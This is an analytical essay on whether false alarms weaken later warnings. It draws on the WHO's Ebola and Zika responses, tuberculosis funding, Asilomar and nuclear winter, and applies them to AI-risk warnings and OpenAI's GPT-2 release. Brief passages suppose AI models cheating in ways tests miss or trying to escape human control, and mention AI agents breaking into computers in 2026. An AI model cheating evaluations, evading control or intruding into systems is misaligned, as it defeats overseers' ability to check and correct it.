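A laboratory in France identified Ebola in samples from Guinea in March 2014, and the WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. *Emails*, an Associated Press investigation (Cheng and Satter, 2015), describes what happened inside the organisation. Two days after the announcement, a memo to its Africa director noted that Ebola had never appeared in Guinea before, that health workers were dying and that Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported possible cases. In mid-April an Ebola expert in the Africa office wrote that staff were seeing only "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. In public, a WHO spokesman said the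 outbreak was no different from earlier ones.

By early June the Ebola outbreak was the largest on record. On 4 June Lucien Manga, a scientist in the WHO's Africa office, told Sylvie Briand, who ran the epidemic diseases department in Geneva, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency. She replied the next day that this would not help control the outbreak and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June she, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others warned the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, in a memo that the virus might soon reach three more countries. But they also warned that governments could see even a meeting of the emergency committee as "a hostile act".

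Chan declared the Ebola emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. According to AFP's *Public health emergencies* (2016), the epidemic eventually infected almost 29,000 people and killed more than 11,300. The WHO took almost 140 days from detecting the Ebola outbreak to declaring an emergency, compared with 38 days for swine flu.

The WHO points out that a declaration is not the same as a response. By 7 May it had already sent 113 experts to the region, compared with the two to five it usually sent to an Ebola outbreak. But a declaration is meant to bring in outside help, and the largest offers, including 3,000 American troops, came only after Chan made one.

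### How much swine flu explains

Adam Kamradt-Scott, a specialist in global health security, argues that accusations of "crying wolf" over swine flu were one of several influences behind the WHO's caution over Ebola. The WHO has little power to compel governments and depends heavily on its reputation. After several investigations into its swine flu alarm, he thinks, it might understandably have waited until Ebola was plainly out of control. *What Went Wrong?* (Kamradt-Scott, 2017) later examined structural, cultural, political and epidemiological factors in the WHO's mistakes from swine flu to Ebola.

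The best support for his claim comes from the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts who met senior staff. Chan had appointed them at the request of the WHO's executive board. The panel called the delay "significant and unjustifiable" and included the earlier criticism over swine flu among its causes. But it listed many other causes, including unreliable data, fear of challenging governments, worries about trade and a culture unused to large emergencies, and it did not rank them. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ gave the criticism more prominence, reporting that the WHO had held off while "smarting from criticism" over swine flu.

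The historian Mark Honigsbaum argues that the WHO's rules for grading emergencies gave Ebola a low priority just as it was crossing borders. The WHO had adopted a new grading system after swine flu, partly to make its decisions more transparent. In March 2014 its officials recommended grade 2 for Ebola, which implied only "moderate public health consequences". On this account, officials did not have to fear criticism in 2014 to give Ebola a low priority, because the response to earlier criticism was already built into the procedures they followed.

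Part of the bias against Ebola was older than swine flu, however. The international rules of 2005 required countries to report any case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human flu, but left officials to judge whether to report Ebola. Abeysinghe argues in *Action and Inaction* that the WHO applied these rules in a way that favoured new diseases that could spread quickly around the world. Swine flu fitted that description despite being mild. Ebola had been known since 1976 and spread through close contact, so the same rules could produce a fast decision in 2009 and a slow one in 2014 even if no one had become more cautious after swine flu.

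In the emails, staff worried mainly about other things. They feared that a declaration would anger the affected governments, damage their economies and interfere with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca that October. Guinea is overwhelmingly Muslim, and new Saudi travel restrictions would have been a political problem for its government. Swine flu is not among the reasons Cheng and Satter report. This is not conclusive, because few officials would write that they were afraid of looking foolish again. A WHO spokesman had asked on Twitter whether critics wanted to "disrupt the economic life of a country" over 130 cases, which is close to the complaint people had made about the WHO in 2010.

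The economic fears were also reasonable. After the declaration, more than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that the WHO had not recommended, and these made it harder to get staff and supplies into the region. Briand said afterwards that for a developing country a declaration was "sort of a death warrant". Someone who had never heard of the swine flu controversy could have objected to a declaration for the same reason.

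The WHO had learned to avoid offending governments long before 2009. In 1970 its director-general reported a cholera outbreak in Guinea that the government had not officially notified. The outbreak was real, but member states condemned him for announcing it. In 2003 the WHO won praise for its handling of SARS, but governments then required future directors-general to consult an emergency committee before raising an alarm. Governments can evidently make an organisation more reluctant to warn by punishing it for correct warnings.

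Member states had also cut the WHO's 2014–15 budget for outbreak and crisis response by 51%, and one department central to emergencies had gone from 90 staff to 36. At a meeting on 2 June, a WHO scientist said the organisation was "overwhelmed with outbreaks". The cuts help explain why its response was weak, but they are a less convincing reason for not declaring an emergency, because an organisation too short of staff to cope has more reason to call for help.

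The WHO declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014, which also counts against the swine flu explanation. The same director-general was in charge, so she can't have been unwilling to declare emergencies in general. But an emergency over polio was safer to declare. The disease already had a vaccine, and the new outbreaks threatened a global campaign to eradicate it, so hardly anyone would have called the alarm exaggerated.

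People outside the WHO misjudged Ebola too. About two dozen earlier outbreaks had caused only some 2,200 infections in total, and most had ended quickly. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola expert from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who had no part in the WHO's embarrassment over swine flu, returned from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked.

Criticism over swine flu therefore doesn't explain the slow response in the spring well, since many well-informed people then expected this outbreak to end like the others. It may explain more of the nine weeks after 4 June, when the WHO's own staff were asking for a declaration. But fear of governments and of economic damage might have delayed the declaration just as long on its own. The criticism probably made officials in Geneva more receptive to those concerns, but the evidence doesn't show that Chan would have acted sooner without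 it.

### The lull in May

There had already been a false all-clear before the June emails. Cases fell from mid-April, and Liberia recorded no new ones between 9 April and the end of May. Guinea's health minister told the WHO's annual assembly that the results were very encouraging. In mid-May the WHO's network of outside experts wound down its operation, and several aid organisations sent their staff to other countries.

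Sierra Leone seemed to have escaped Ebola. Kekulé (2015) writes in *Learning from Ebola Virus* that an American company, Metabiota, tested more than 160 samples there and found no trace of the virus. The president called the country Ebola-free until the last week of May, and the WHO repeated the claim without checking it. Kekulé considers this the worst mistake of the early epidemic.

In fact the virus was already spreading in Sierra Leone. A traditional healer who had treated sick people from Guinea died on 30 April, and some mourners at her funeral became infected. Sierra Leone confirmed its first case on 25 May. By the last week of July, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were together recording more than 250 cases a week. The virus had probably also crossed back into Guinea just as the original outbreak there was dying out.

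The earlier fall in cases was partly an illusion. Many families hid sick relatives because they had heard that foreign medical teams were stealing blood or spreading the disease. The Guinean government shared figures only for confirmed cases, which kept the total down. Armand Sprecher, a doctor with the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), later said one clue was that few patients were coming to its clinics, but those who did were close to death. When an outbreak is really ending, he said, clinics still admit many people with suspicious symptoms, but few of them have Ebola.

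David Heymann, who had helped design the WHO's network, said that responders normally stay until two full incubation periods, or 42 days, have passed without a case. They did not wait that long in Guinea. The rule would not have been enough by itself, because Liberia passed the 42-day test and then had a new surge in July. Liberia's own figures could not reveal an undetected outbreak across the border.

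AI researchers could misread a fall in recorded bad behaviour in the same way, because models might be cheating in ways that existing tests don't catch. Sprecher noticed the problem because MSF was still treating patients, but an AI field that had dismissed its testers would have fewer people able to notice.

### Who kept warning

MSF was among the first to warn of the Ebola epidemic, and it stayed when others left. According to Kekulé, it heard of suspected cases in Sierra Leone in March and immediately warned the health ministry and the local WHO office, but they preferred Metabiota's reassuring results. When MSF said in June that the epidemic was out of control, WHO officials accused it of exaggerating and causing unnecessary panic.

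MSF's head of mission in Guinea, Marc Poncin, told Cheng and Satter that the WHO kept contradicting MSF's warnings. He said this pleased a government that "didn't want to frighten investors". On 30 July, MSF's international president, Joanne Liu, urged Chan in person to declare an emergency. Later that summer, Chan asked her whether MSF could tone down its public criticism.

MSF had more than ten years' experience of Ebola, and one of its specialists had suspected the disease before the laboratory confirmed it. A British doctor in Freetown remembered both WHO and MSF officials telling him in March that there was no risk of a major urban outbreak, but MSF as an organisation had warned consistently for months. Its record was not enough to bring in the help it wanted. In late July a sick traveller took the virus to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities, and in early August two infected American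 aid workers arrived in the United States for treatment. Kevin De Cock, who led the American disease-control team in Liberia, thought the American cases did most to change how the world saw the epidemic.

MSF was right and had never stopped warning, but it could not declare an emergency itself, and the organisation that could was telling people not to panic. This makes it harder to rely on a group such as MIRI to keep warnings credible after other AI researchers have stopped giving them.

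### Israel's alerts in 1973

In the spring of 1973 Israel received intelligence that Egypt was planning to attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, took the threat more seriously, and the army went on a heightened alert that lasted into August. The alert cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds, and no attack came.

By early October, Egyptian and Syrian forces were massing again, but Zeira still thought war unlikely. The government approved a large-scale call-up of reserves only on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before both countries attacked.

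Historians disagree about whether the spring alert contributed to the delay. Some argue that leaders who had paid for one false alarm did not want to pay for another, and that Zeira's advice carried more weight because he had been right in May. Others mostly blame military intelligence's belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Zeira held this belief before the spring alert, so a false alarm is not needed to explain his mistake. Uri Bar-Joseph, who has written at length about the failure, emphasises the conduct of Zeira and a few of his colleagues. Historians also disagree about whether the spring warning was false, since Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, may have intended to attack in May and then postponed it.

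The case is an imperfect test of the raised threshold because Zeira had not given the false alarm. He had dismissed the danger, so if the spring alert had an effect, part of it was probably to increase his influence. An AI stand-down could also increase the influence of people who had always called the risk overblown. They would appear to have been right, and ministers might reasonably consult them first when warnings resumed.

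### The swing back over Zika

If criticism for a false alarm makes an organisation slower to warn, criticism for a late warning should make it faster. The WHO's response to Zika fits this pattern. In November 2015, a panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) published its findings on Ebola. In LSHTM's *Independent panel of global experts calls for critical reforms*, the panel's co-chair Ashish Jha called the WHO's delay in sounding the alarm the "most egregious failure". Ten weeks later, on 1 February 2016, the WHO declared an international emergency over the Zika virus in the Americas.

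The evidence on Zika was much less certain than it had been for Ebola. Zika is very rarely fatal and about 80% of infected people have no symptoms, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The WHO's institutional and legal role in communicable disease epidemics* (2016). The worry was that infection during pregnancy might cause microcephaly, in which babies are born with abnormally small heads. Nobody had proved the connection when Chan declared the emergency.

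Several observers thought Ebola explained the decision. In January, Medical Xpress (2016) reported that the public health specialists Lucey and Gostin were urging the WHO to convene an emergency committee. Gostin called early action the "critical lesson" of Ebola. After the declaration, the infectious disease physician Sanjaya Senanayake told the Australian medical newsletter MJA InSight that Ebola was the reason the WHO had moved so quickly. *A multi-faceted pandemic*, a review of Zika research, also links the prompt response to criticism over Ebola. But it adds that Brazil, the country at the centre of the outbreak, belonged to the G20 and was about to host the Olympics. The WHO might have hurried for those reasons too.

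The Zika declaration was not obviously quick either. The news site Quartz noted that it came nine months after the outbreak began, while the Ebola declaration came a little over seven months after the first known case. Devpolicy's *Zika* (2016) called it "arguably still belated", given the evidence available in 2015. But Zika had seemed harmless until late 2015, when doctors suspected a link with birth defects. The stronger sign of a lower threshold is that the WHO acted on Zika when this link was only suspected, but had waited through months of confirmed deaths from Ebola.

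The WHO also made this alarm less burdensome. A commentary in Global Policy noted that the emergency covered the possible consequences of Zika rather than the virus itself, and came without drastic recommendations. The writer suspected that the WHO was seeking a middle course after overreacting to swine flu and underreacting to Ebola. Under the formula above, a less burdensome precaution directly lowers the threshold, and it may also reduce the blame if the alarm proves false. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel had similarly proposed an intermediate level of alert, because the existing rules offered only a full emergency or none.

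One reversal after Ebola can't prove that blame controls the WHO's threshold for warning, but it fits that explanation better than a permanent loss of nerve would. The order of events is less encouraging for AI researchers. Severe criticism of the WHO for waiting came only after thousands of people had died. Researchers who saw the first signs that their reassurance was wrong might already have been mocked for years over the original warning, and nobody would yet be blaming them for the reassurance, so they would have the most to fear from another false alarm when a warning could do the most good.

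## How tuberculosis, genetic engineering and nuclear winter fared when concern returned

The WHO raised alarms over swine flu, Ebola and Zika within seven years, but decades could pass between AI researchers declaring alignment easy and warning of danger again. Three other fields show what can happen over longer periods. American governments cut much of their funding for tuberculosis control after cases fell, and later had to restore it. Biologists who had called for strict rules on genetic engineering soon helped to relax them, and years later biologists warned about other kinds of experiment. Scientists who had warned that a nuclear war could freeze the planet lost most of their audience around the end of the Cold War, and some of them renewed the warning in 2007.

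This section covers these three cases because concern returned in each, so they can't show how often a field regains its audience. A field that lowered its concern and was never listened to again would be much harder to find. The cases are more useful for distinguishing the effects of lost credibility from those of lost staff and political change.

### Tuberculosis and federal money

Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air. Doctors have been able to cure it with drugs since the 1940s. But patients must take several drugs for months, and those who stop early can relapse with bacteria that the drugs no longer kill. In the United States, cases fell by about 5% a year as treatment spread, and the number of sanatoriums fell from more than 700 in 1938 to a handful by 1970.

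The federal government then ended its dedicated grants for tuberculosis control. According to Reichman's *The U-shaped Curve of Concern* (1991), these grants totalled over $20 million in 1969 and disappeared in 1970–72. The states instead received general health grants, which they could spend on tuberculosis or on anything they thought more urgent. According to CDC's *TB Notes* (2000), a collection of articles on the history of tuberculosis control, many health departments eventually moved the money to other programmes.

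| Year | Dedicated federal grants | National cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Over $20 million | Falling |
| 1973–81 | None | Falling |
| 1982 | $1 million | Falling |
| 1983 | $5 million | Falling |
| 1991 | $9 million | Rising since 1985 |
| 1992 | $15 million | At their peak |
| 1993 | $73 million | Falling |
| 1994 | Over $117 million | Falling |

Prices almost quadrupled between 1969 and 1991, so the 1991 grants bought only about an eighth of what the 1969 grants had. Grants did not come close to their 1969 value until 1993.

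People who knew how to control tuberculosis were leaving in the years after the grants ended, but cases kept falling for twelve years, so the cuts looked harmless to anyone who checked only the number of cases. CDC had been lending doctors to state health departments, but it found fewer recruits after 1967, and the last of the original group left the field in 1978. When CDC moved its tuberculosis research section from Washington to Atlanta, many staff retired or took other jobs.

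Reichman, a lung specialist in New Jersey, described in a 1972 conference paper what became known as the U-shaped curve of concern. When a disease declines, controlling it seems less urgent, so governments withdraw the money that had helped reduce it, and the disease comes back.

New York City spent about $40 million a year on tuberculosis from 1968 to 1973. After a fiscal crisis, it spent $23–25 million in 1978, a cut of well over half after inflation. In 1979 it lost a state contract that had paid for half the programme. The number of clinics fell from 24 to 8. *Tuberculosis in New York City* (Frieden et al., 1995) found that the city's cases nearly tripled between 1978 and 1992, and that the share of patients with drug-resistant bacteria more than doubled.

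Brudney and Dobkin (1991), in *Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City*, followed 224 patients admitted to a large public hospital in the first nine months of 1988. The hospital sent 178 of them home on treatment and lost track of 89% of those before they finished it. Within a year, 48 were back in hospital with active tuberculosis. Doctors discharged 40 of these on treatment again and lost track of at least 35.

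HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, makes tuberculosis much more likely, and about half the patients in the study had the virus. Tuberculosis would probably have risen whatever the city did. Most news reports blamed the city's epidemic on AIDS and homelessness, but the city had begun its cuts before anyone had heard of AIDS, and patients without AIDS were more likely to abandon treatment than patients with it. A working programme would have kept more patients on their drugs, so fewer would have infected other people.

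Specialists had warned about this for years. Brudney and Dobkin list a long series of task force recommendations and the cuts the city made despite them. Two directors of the city's programme, writing in CDC's collection, recall that repeated warnings from experts and panels increased neither concern nor funding.

Distrust is a poor explanation for the shortfall in tuberculosis funding, because officials in Washington accepted much of what the specialists told them. The health secretary endorsed a plan to eliminate the disease from the United States by 2010. Congress authorised $36 million for tuberculosis control but provided only $9.1 million in 1991, which Reichman blamed on competition from other political priorities. The specialists had also never said that the danger was over, so nobody could fault them for false reassurance.

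Two events in 1991 changed the politics. Tuberculosis that resisted the main drugs spread through several New York hospitals and infected some health workers. Brudney had also phoned the city's health department to say she suspected drug resistance was rising, so Thomas Frieden, a young federal epidemiologist working there, surveyed every positive laboratory culture in the city for a month. He found that 19% were resistant to the two most important drugs, compared with 3% in a national survey. Half the patients had been treated before, and a third of those had the resistant form.

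The press covered the story, and federal grants rose eightfold within about two years. The CDC attributes the increase to the outbreaks, the high death rate among people with HIV and the infection of health workers. It is hard to say how much the survey added. The outbreaks alone might have been enough to bring the increase, but without the survey, officials could have treated them as a problem for a few badly run hospitals.

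Once the money came, New York recovered quickly. Its main tool was directly observed therapy, in which a health worker watches the patient swallow each dose. The programme grew from fewer than 100 patients to nearly 1,300, and the city's cases fell by 21% between 1992 and 1994. Cases resistant to the main drugs fell from 441 in 1992 to 38 in 1998. Frieden and colleagues credit the decline mainly to more patients finishing their treatment. Frieden had been running the programme, so he was judging his own work, but his team also checked for unreported cases and found very few.

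New York City needed money and staff, but the treatment method it needed already existed. Mississippi had used directly observed therapy statewide since the mid-1980s. Hiring was still so slow that New York's tuberculosis doctors did new employees' medical examinations themselves to avoid the usual delay of several months. AI researchers returning after a stand-down would probably need new methods as well as new staff.

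The case also suggests that being believed again may not be enough to restore funding. Ministers who fully accepted a renewed AI warning might still, like Congress in 1991, provide a quarter of the money until an accident forced them to find the rest. Funding can also stop growing before the work is finished. By 2000, CDC staff were complaining that federal tuberculosis funding had been flat since 1994 and was losing value to inflation.

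### Genetic engineering and its rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the product, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Paul Berg recalls fears that it would create new plagues, alter human evolution or permanently damage the environment. Berg had led some of the first experiments at Stanford University, so he was warning about his own work.

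In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks better. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the meeting as contentious and gruelling. Most of those present agreed to resume the research under strict guidelines.

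The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued guidelines for genetic engineering in June 1976. They banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and sorted the rest into levels of precaution, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) notes that on the same day the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting on whether to ban the research altogether. A ban would have covered Harvard and MIT. The council eventually allowed the work under local rules.

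Genetic engineering went from the letter to national rules in less than two years, though no accident had occurred. Tuberculosis specialists had waited far longer for money to fight a disease that was killing people. The biologists probably succeeded faster partly because they were asking for restrictions on themselves, which they could begin observing before any official agreed. Grace, who also wrote about crying wolf, describes the people who drew up the Asilomar guidelines as mostly scientists. Critics could not easily accuse them of inventing a danger to gain money or power, though some tried.

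Within a few years, many of the same scientists had changed their minds. Tests suggested that the weakened bacteria most of them used survived poorly outside the laboratory and were very unlikely to start an epidemic. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, later said publicly that he regretted it. By the beginning of 1979, Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, was worried that officials were not relaxing the guidelines fast enough. NIH relaxed them in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. In the late 1970s Congress considered several bills that would have extended the rules to private companies, but passed none.

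The alarm over genetic engineering was false, and the all-clear that followed has held up for half a century. The history therefore shows only how people treat scientists who withdraw a warning correctly.

The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* lists several opinions of the episode. Some people see the conference as self-promotion by a small and powerful group, some think it alarmed the public for no good reason, and others consider it a success for self-regulation. The later record fits the favourable view best, because biologists worried about a new technique tended to cite Asilomar as a model. Berg's earlier false alarm had evidently not disqualified him by 2015, when he joined other scientists in urging caution over editing the genes of human embryos. The scientific academies of several countries held a summit on the subject that December.

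In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that viruses made this way could cause a pandemic through an accident or terrorism, and the argument over "gain-of-function" research began. A US advisory board asked journals to withhold details of the work but later changed its mind, and the journals published them. In January 2012 flu researchers also voluntarily paused such work for a year. In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some of these experiments. It lifted the funding pause in 2017 and introduced a system of reviews.

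In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science about "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Mirror bacteria might escape the defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody could yet make them, and the group asked researchers not to try without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of its members had hoped to build mirror cells themselves.

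Relaxing the 1970s rules does not seem to have made either warning much less credible. Opponents could have argued that biologists had panicked before, but people responded quickly and argued mostly about the particular viruses and molecules. This is weak evidence, though, because H5N1 had already killed hundreds of people, so critics of the ferret experiments did not have to rely on the reputation of biologists. Most of those critics had played no part in Asilomar. A better test would be a second warning about ordinary recombinant DNA from the people who had said it was safe, but they have had no reason to give one.

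The biologists also still had a way to respond, because NIH had relaxed its guidelines without abolishing them and the committee that advised on them kept meeting. When doctors wanted to try gene therapy in patients, the committee reviewed the first trials. A field that disbanded such a body would have to persuade a government to create it again, which could be difficult even if everyone trusted the field.

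### Nuclear winter and scientific attention

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks described how smoke from cities set on fire by a nuclear war might affect the atmosphere. The following year Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Carl Sagan estimated the cooling. In their account, sunlight heats the black smoke and lifts it into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds that would otherwise wash it out, and it spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for months. They projected that the interiors of continents could cool to about −25 °C, a "nuclear winter" that would also reach countries far from the war.

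Sagan, an astronomer with a famous television series, took the warning to the public and suggested that humanity might die out. In the journal Foreign Affairs, Sagan (1983) wrote that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than claims where less is at stake. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* describes the attacks that followed, some from conservatives who supported nuclear weapons and others from scientists who resented his use of fame for advocacy.

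The US government took the science seriously without changing its policy. Congress ordered a Pentagon review, which agreed in 1985 that fires from a nuclear war might have major effects on the climate. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reports that the review concluded this only strengthened the case for preventing war through deterrence, as the government was already trying to do. Sagan told Congress that he would have given the review a D as a student paper. Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary, called Sagan's testimony "a shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement" (Los Angeles Times, *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*).

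In 1986 Thompson and Schneider, two climate modellers who had studied nuclear winter from early on, lowered the estimate of its severity in *Nuclear winter reappraised*. They used newer models that included winds and heat stored in the oceans, both of which the 1983 calculation had left out. They expected a cooling closer to autumn than to winter and now considered the most apocalyptic outcomes very unlikely, but they still thought the cooling could ruin harvests.

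Five months later, in the Wall Street Journal, the critic Russell Seitz treated a partial correction of the theory as grounds to dismiss it entirely. *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986) opened by quoting Sagan on standards of evidence and declared the theory dead, along with the "Population Bomb". According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, large studies in the 1980s weakened the most extreme predictions but confirmed that a war between the superpowers would cool the planet catastrophically.

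Sagan then made a testable forecast. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, he said on American television that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could have effects like those of Mount Tambora's 1815 eruption, which led to a "year without a summer". He thought harvests would probably fail in South Asia, and perhaps across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

Iraqi forces did set fire to the wells, and Zimmer (1992) described the results in Discover magazine. Most of the smoke rose only about two miles, and some reached four, well below the stratosphere. It was about half as dark as researchers had expected. It also mixed with water, so rain probably washed it out of the air sooner. Firefighters put out the last of some 650 fires in November, although early estimates had allowed up to three years. Kuwait was sometimes 20 degrees Fahrenheit colder than normal, but the Asian monsoon still arrived.

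Richard Turco, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, had also forecast widespread effects from the fires. He called comparisons with nuclear winter "irrelevant" because the wells produced less than 1% of the smoke that a full nuclear war would. That defence is only partly convincing, because he had used the same methods as for nuclear winter to work out how far the smoke would rise, and several researchers said they would have to revise their nuclear winter figures too, although the basic theory would survive. Turco also complained that television reports leave out the qualifications, so that "you get saddled with one prediction".

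Critics used the mistake against Sagan. The Dallas Morning News article *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (July 1992) said he had been "burned" by the fires. The physicist Fred Singer also cited the fires against Sagan in an article for the Independent Institute, a think tank, and called nuclear winter politics disguised as science. Zimmer thought that many people might now also wonder whether to believe the same kind of scientist about global warming.

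Nuclear winter had lost most of its audience before Sagan's failed forecast, so the forecast can't explain the loss. Scouras and colleagues find that research had nearly stopped by the end of the Cold War in 1991, mainly because the end of the Cold War made a large nuclear war seem much less likely. They also cite the mixing of science with politics, persistent uncertainties and a lack of practical policies. Their ranking of these causes is a judgment based on scientific and policy papers. They did not study newspapers or public opinion, where damage to Sagan's reputation would have been easiest to see.

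Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, about sixteen years after it had faded. Brian Toon, who had also co-written the 1983 paper, worked with the climate scientist Alan Robock and others to study the effects of a war between India and Pakistan, both recent nuclear powers. They found that even this much smaller war could cool the whole planet, and that a war between the United States and Russia could still cause cooling as severe as the last ice age, although both countries had far fewer weapons than before.

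Toon and his colleagues could return to nuclear winter partly because they had not lost their skills. Other scientists had kept improving climate models to study global warming, and the models could also simulate smoke. New York's tuberculosis programme had no such help when it rebuilt its clinics. Some AI safety skills might survive in the same way if alignment research were cut back. Companies would still want to find out why their products misbehave, for instance, but they would have less commercial reason to study whether a model might try to escape human control.

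Scientists returned to nuclear winter long before governments did. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for much of the later work on food and the oceans, but the research drew little notice in Washington for a decade. Ross dates the change to 2017 and attributes it to a crisis over North Korea, a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, the modernisation of nuclear arsenals and the return of weapons laboratories to the research. He does not think the science had become more persuasive. Congress ordered a new study in its defence legislation for 2021, about thirty years after the first wave of interest ended.

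Even then the subject had little influence on policy. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023) conclude in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* that the consequences of using nuclear weapons have remained incidental to nuclear policy since the first findings. If so, the scientists who returned in 2007 had never had much influence to regain.

Critics did hold the 1980s against nuclear winter researchers. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a blog hostile to the theory, contrasts Robock's single-digit cooling with the −25 °C of 1983. It repeats an old complaint by George Rathjens of MIT that nuclear winter was the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember, and quotes the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in 1986 that the subject was notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity". The temperature comparison is misleading, because the 1983 figure is for the middle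 of continents after a huge war, while Robock's figures are usually global averages and many are for a much smaller war. But the quotations are real, and critics were still using them thirty years later.

It is harder to tell whether such attacks changed what experts believed. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would have a negligible effect on the climate. Ross, who sides with the university researchers, points out that the weapons laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy and that their staff write of "the nuclear winter community" as if it were a separate group. But there is also a real technical disagreement, mostly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, and the Kuwait fires had shown that scientists could get this wrong.

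The study that Congress had ordered, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, appeared in June 2025. It treats the danger as real but finds large uncertainties at every step, from the number of weapons used to the effects on food and trade. The committee did no modelling of its own. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have, and proposed new scenarios of between one and 2,000. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*, the message at the launch was to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

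Nuclear winter resembles the AI warnings more closely than the other two cases. It concerns an unprecedented catastrophe that scientists can study only indirectly, and some of the theory's best-informed critics work for institutions with a stake in the answer. Its supporters regained scientific attention despite a damaged reputation, but it took world events to regain the attention of Congress. Critics used a lowered estimate and one bad forecast about oil fires against them for decades, even though they had never said that a nuclear war would be safe for the climate. AI researchers who had declared alignment easy would have given their critics much more to quote.

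## What happened to AI risk warnings between 2019 and 2026

AI warnings have already been through a milder version of the cycle described in the last section. Official concern about AI rose in 2023, fell out of favour in 2025 and began to return in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke into computers. The field never declared alignment easy during those years, so this is only a partial test. But critics could cite old warnings to cast doubt on the new ones, and politicians had to decide whether to act on a concern that Washington had recently dropped.

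### GPT-2 and OpenAI's change of mind

In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and OpenAI released a much smaller version instead. The company was worried about misuse such as spam and fake news, but journalists were soon writing about AI research that was "too dangerous to release", as The Gradient's *OpenAI* noted at the time.

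Some researchers thought OpenAI was being sensibly careful when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, while others called the decision a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. The digital rights group EFF thought the debate was worth having but criticised OpenAI for "hinting about dangers without backing them up". A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), was shocked by how well the model wrote, but also discussed accusations that the company wanted hype. So about four years before the best-known warnings of extinction, some people already suspected OpenAI of exaggerating danger to advertise its products.

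OpenAI then released the model in stages. The first version was 8% of the full size and the second about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. A version about half the full size came out in August with a report on the first six months, and the full model followed in November. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI said in the report that it had found no malicious uses of the versions already available. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had built their own copies of the full model.

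OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 turned out to be a false alarm. Delaying the full release by nine months wasn't necessarily unreasonable, since waiting had few drawbacks. A better criticism is that the delay could not prevent much harm when other groups could build the same model. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, made this point in 2019, though she thought the staged release might set a useful precedent.

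OpenAI largely took the warning back in March 2025. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* described the GPT-2 decision as an example of treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, to arrive suddenly, but now expected a series of gradually improving systems. Fortune (2025) took this as an admission that some of the company's critics had been right.

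Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history, since it had in fact released GPT-2 gradually. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned against concluding that OpenAI had simply "looked silly". He thought people who drew that lesson without understanding exactly what the mistake had been would respond too late to a real danger.

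Eighteen months later, an essay on OpenAI's website said that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution". Its author expected AI systems to take on more and more of the work of building their successors, and worried that nobody was prepared. In under eight years, OpenAI had raised an alarm, partly withdrawn it, and raised another. The 2019 alarm was about people misusing a model and the 2026 one was mainly about how fast AI was improving, but a casual reader might not notice the difference.

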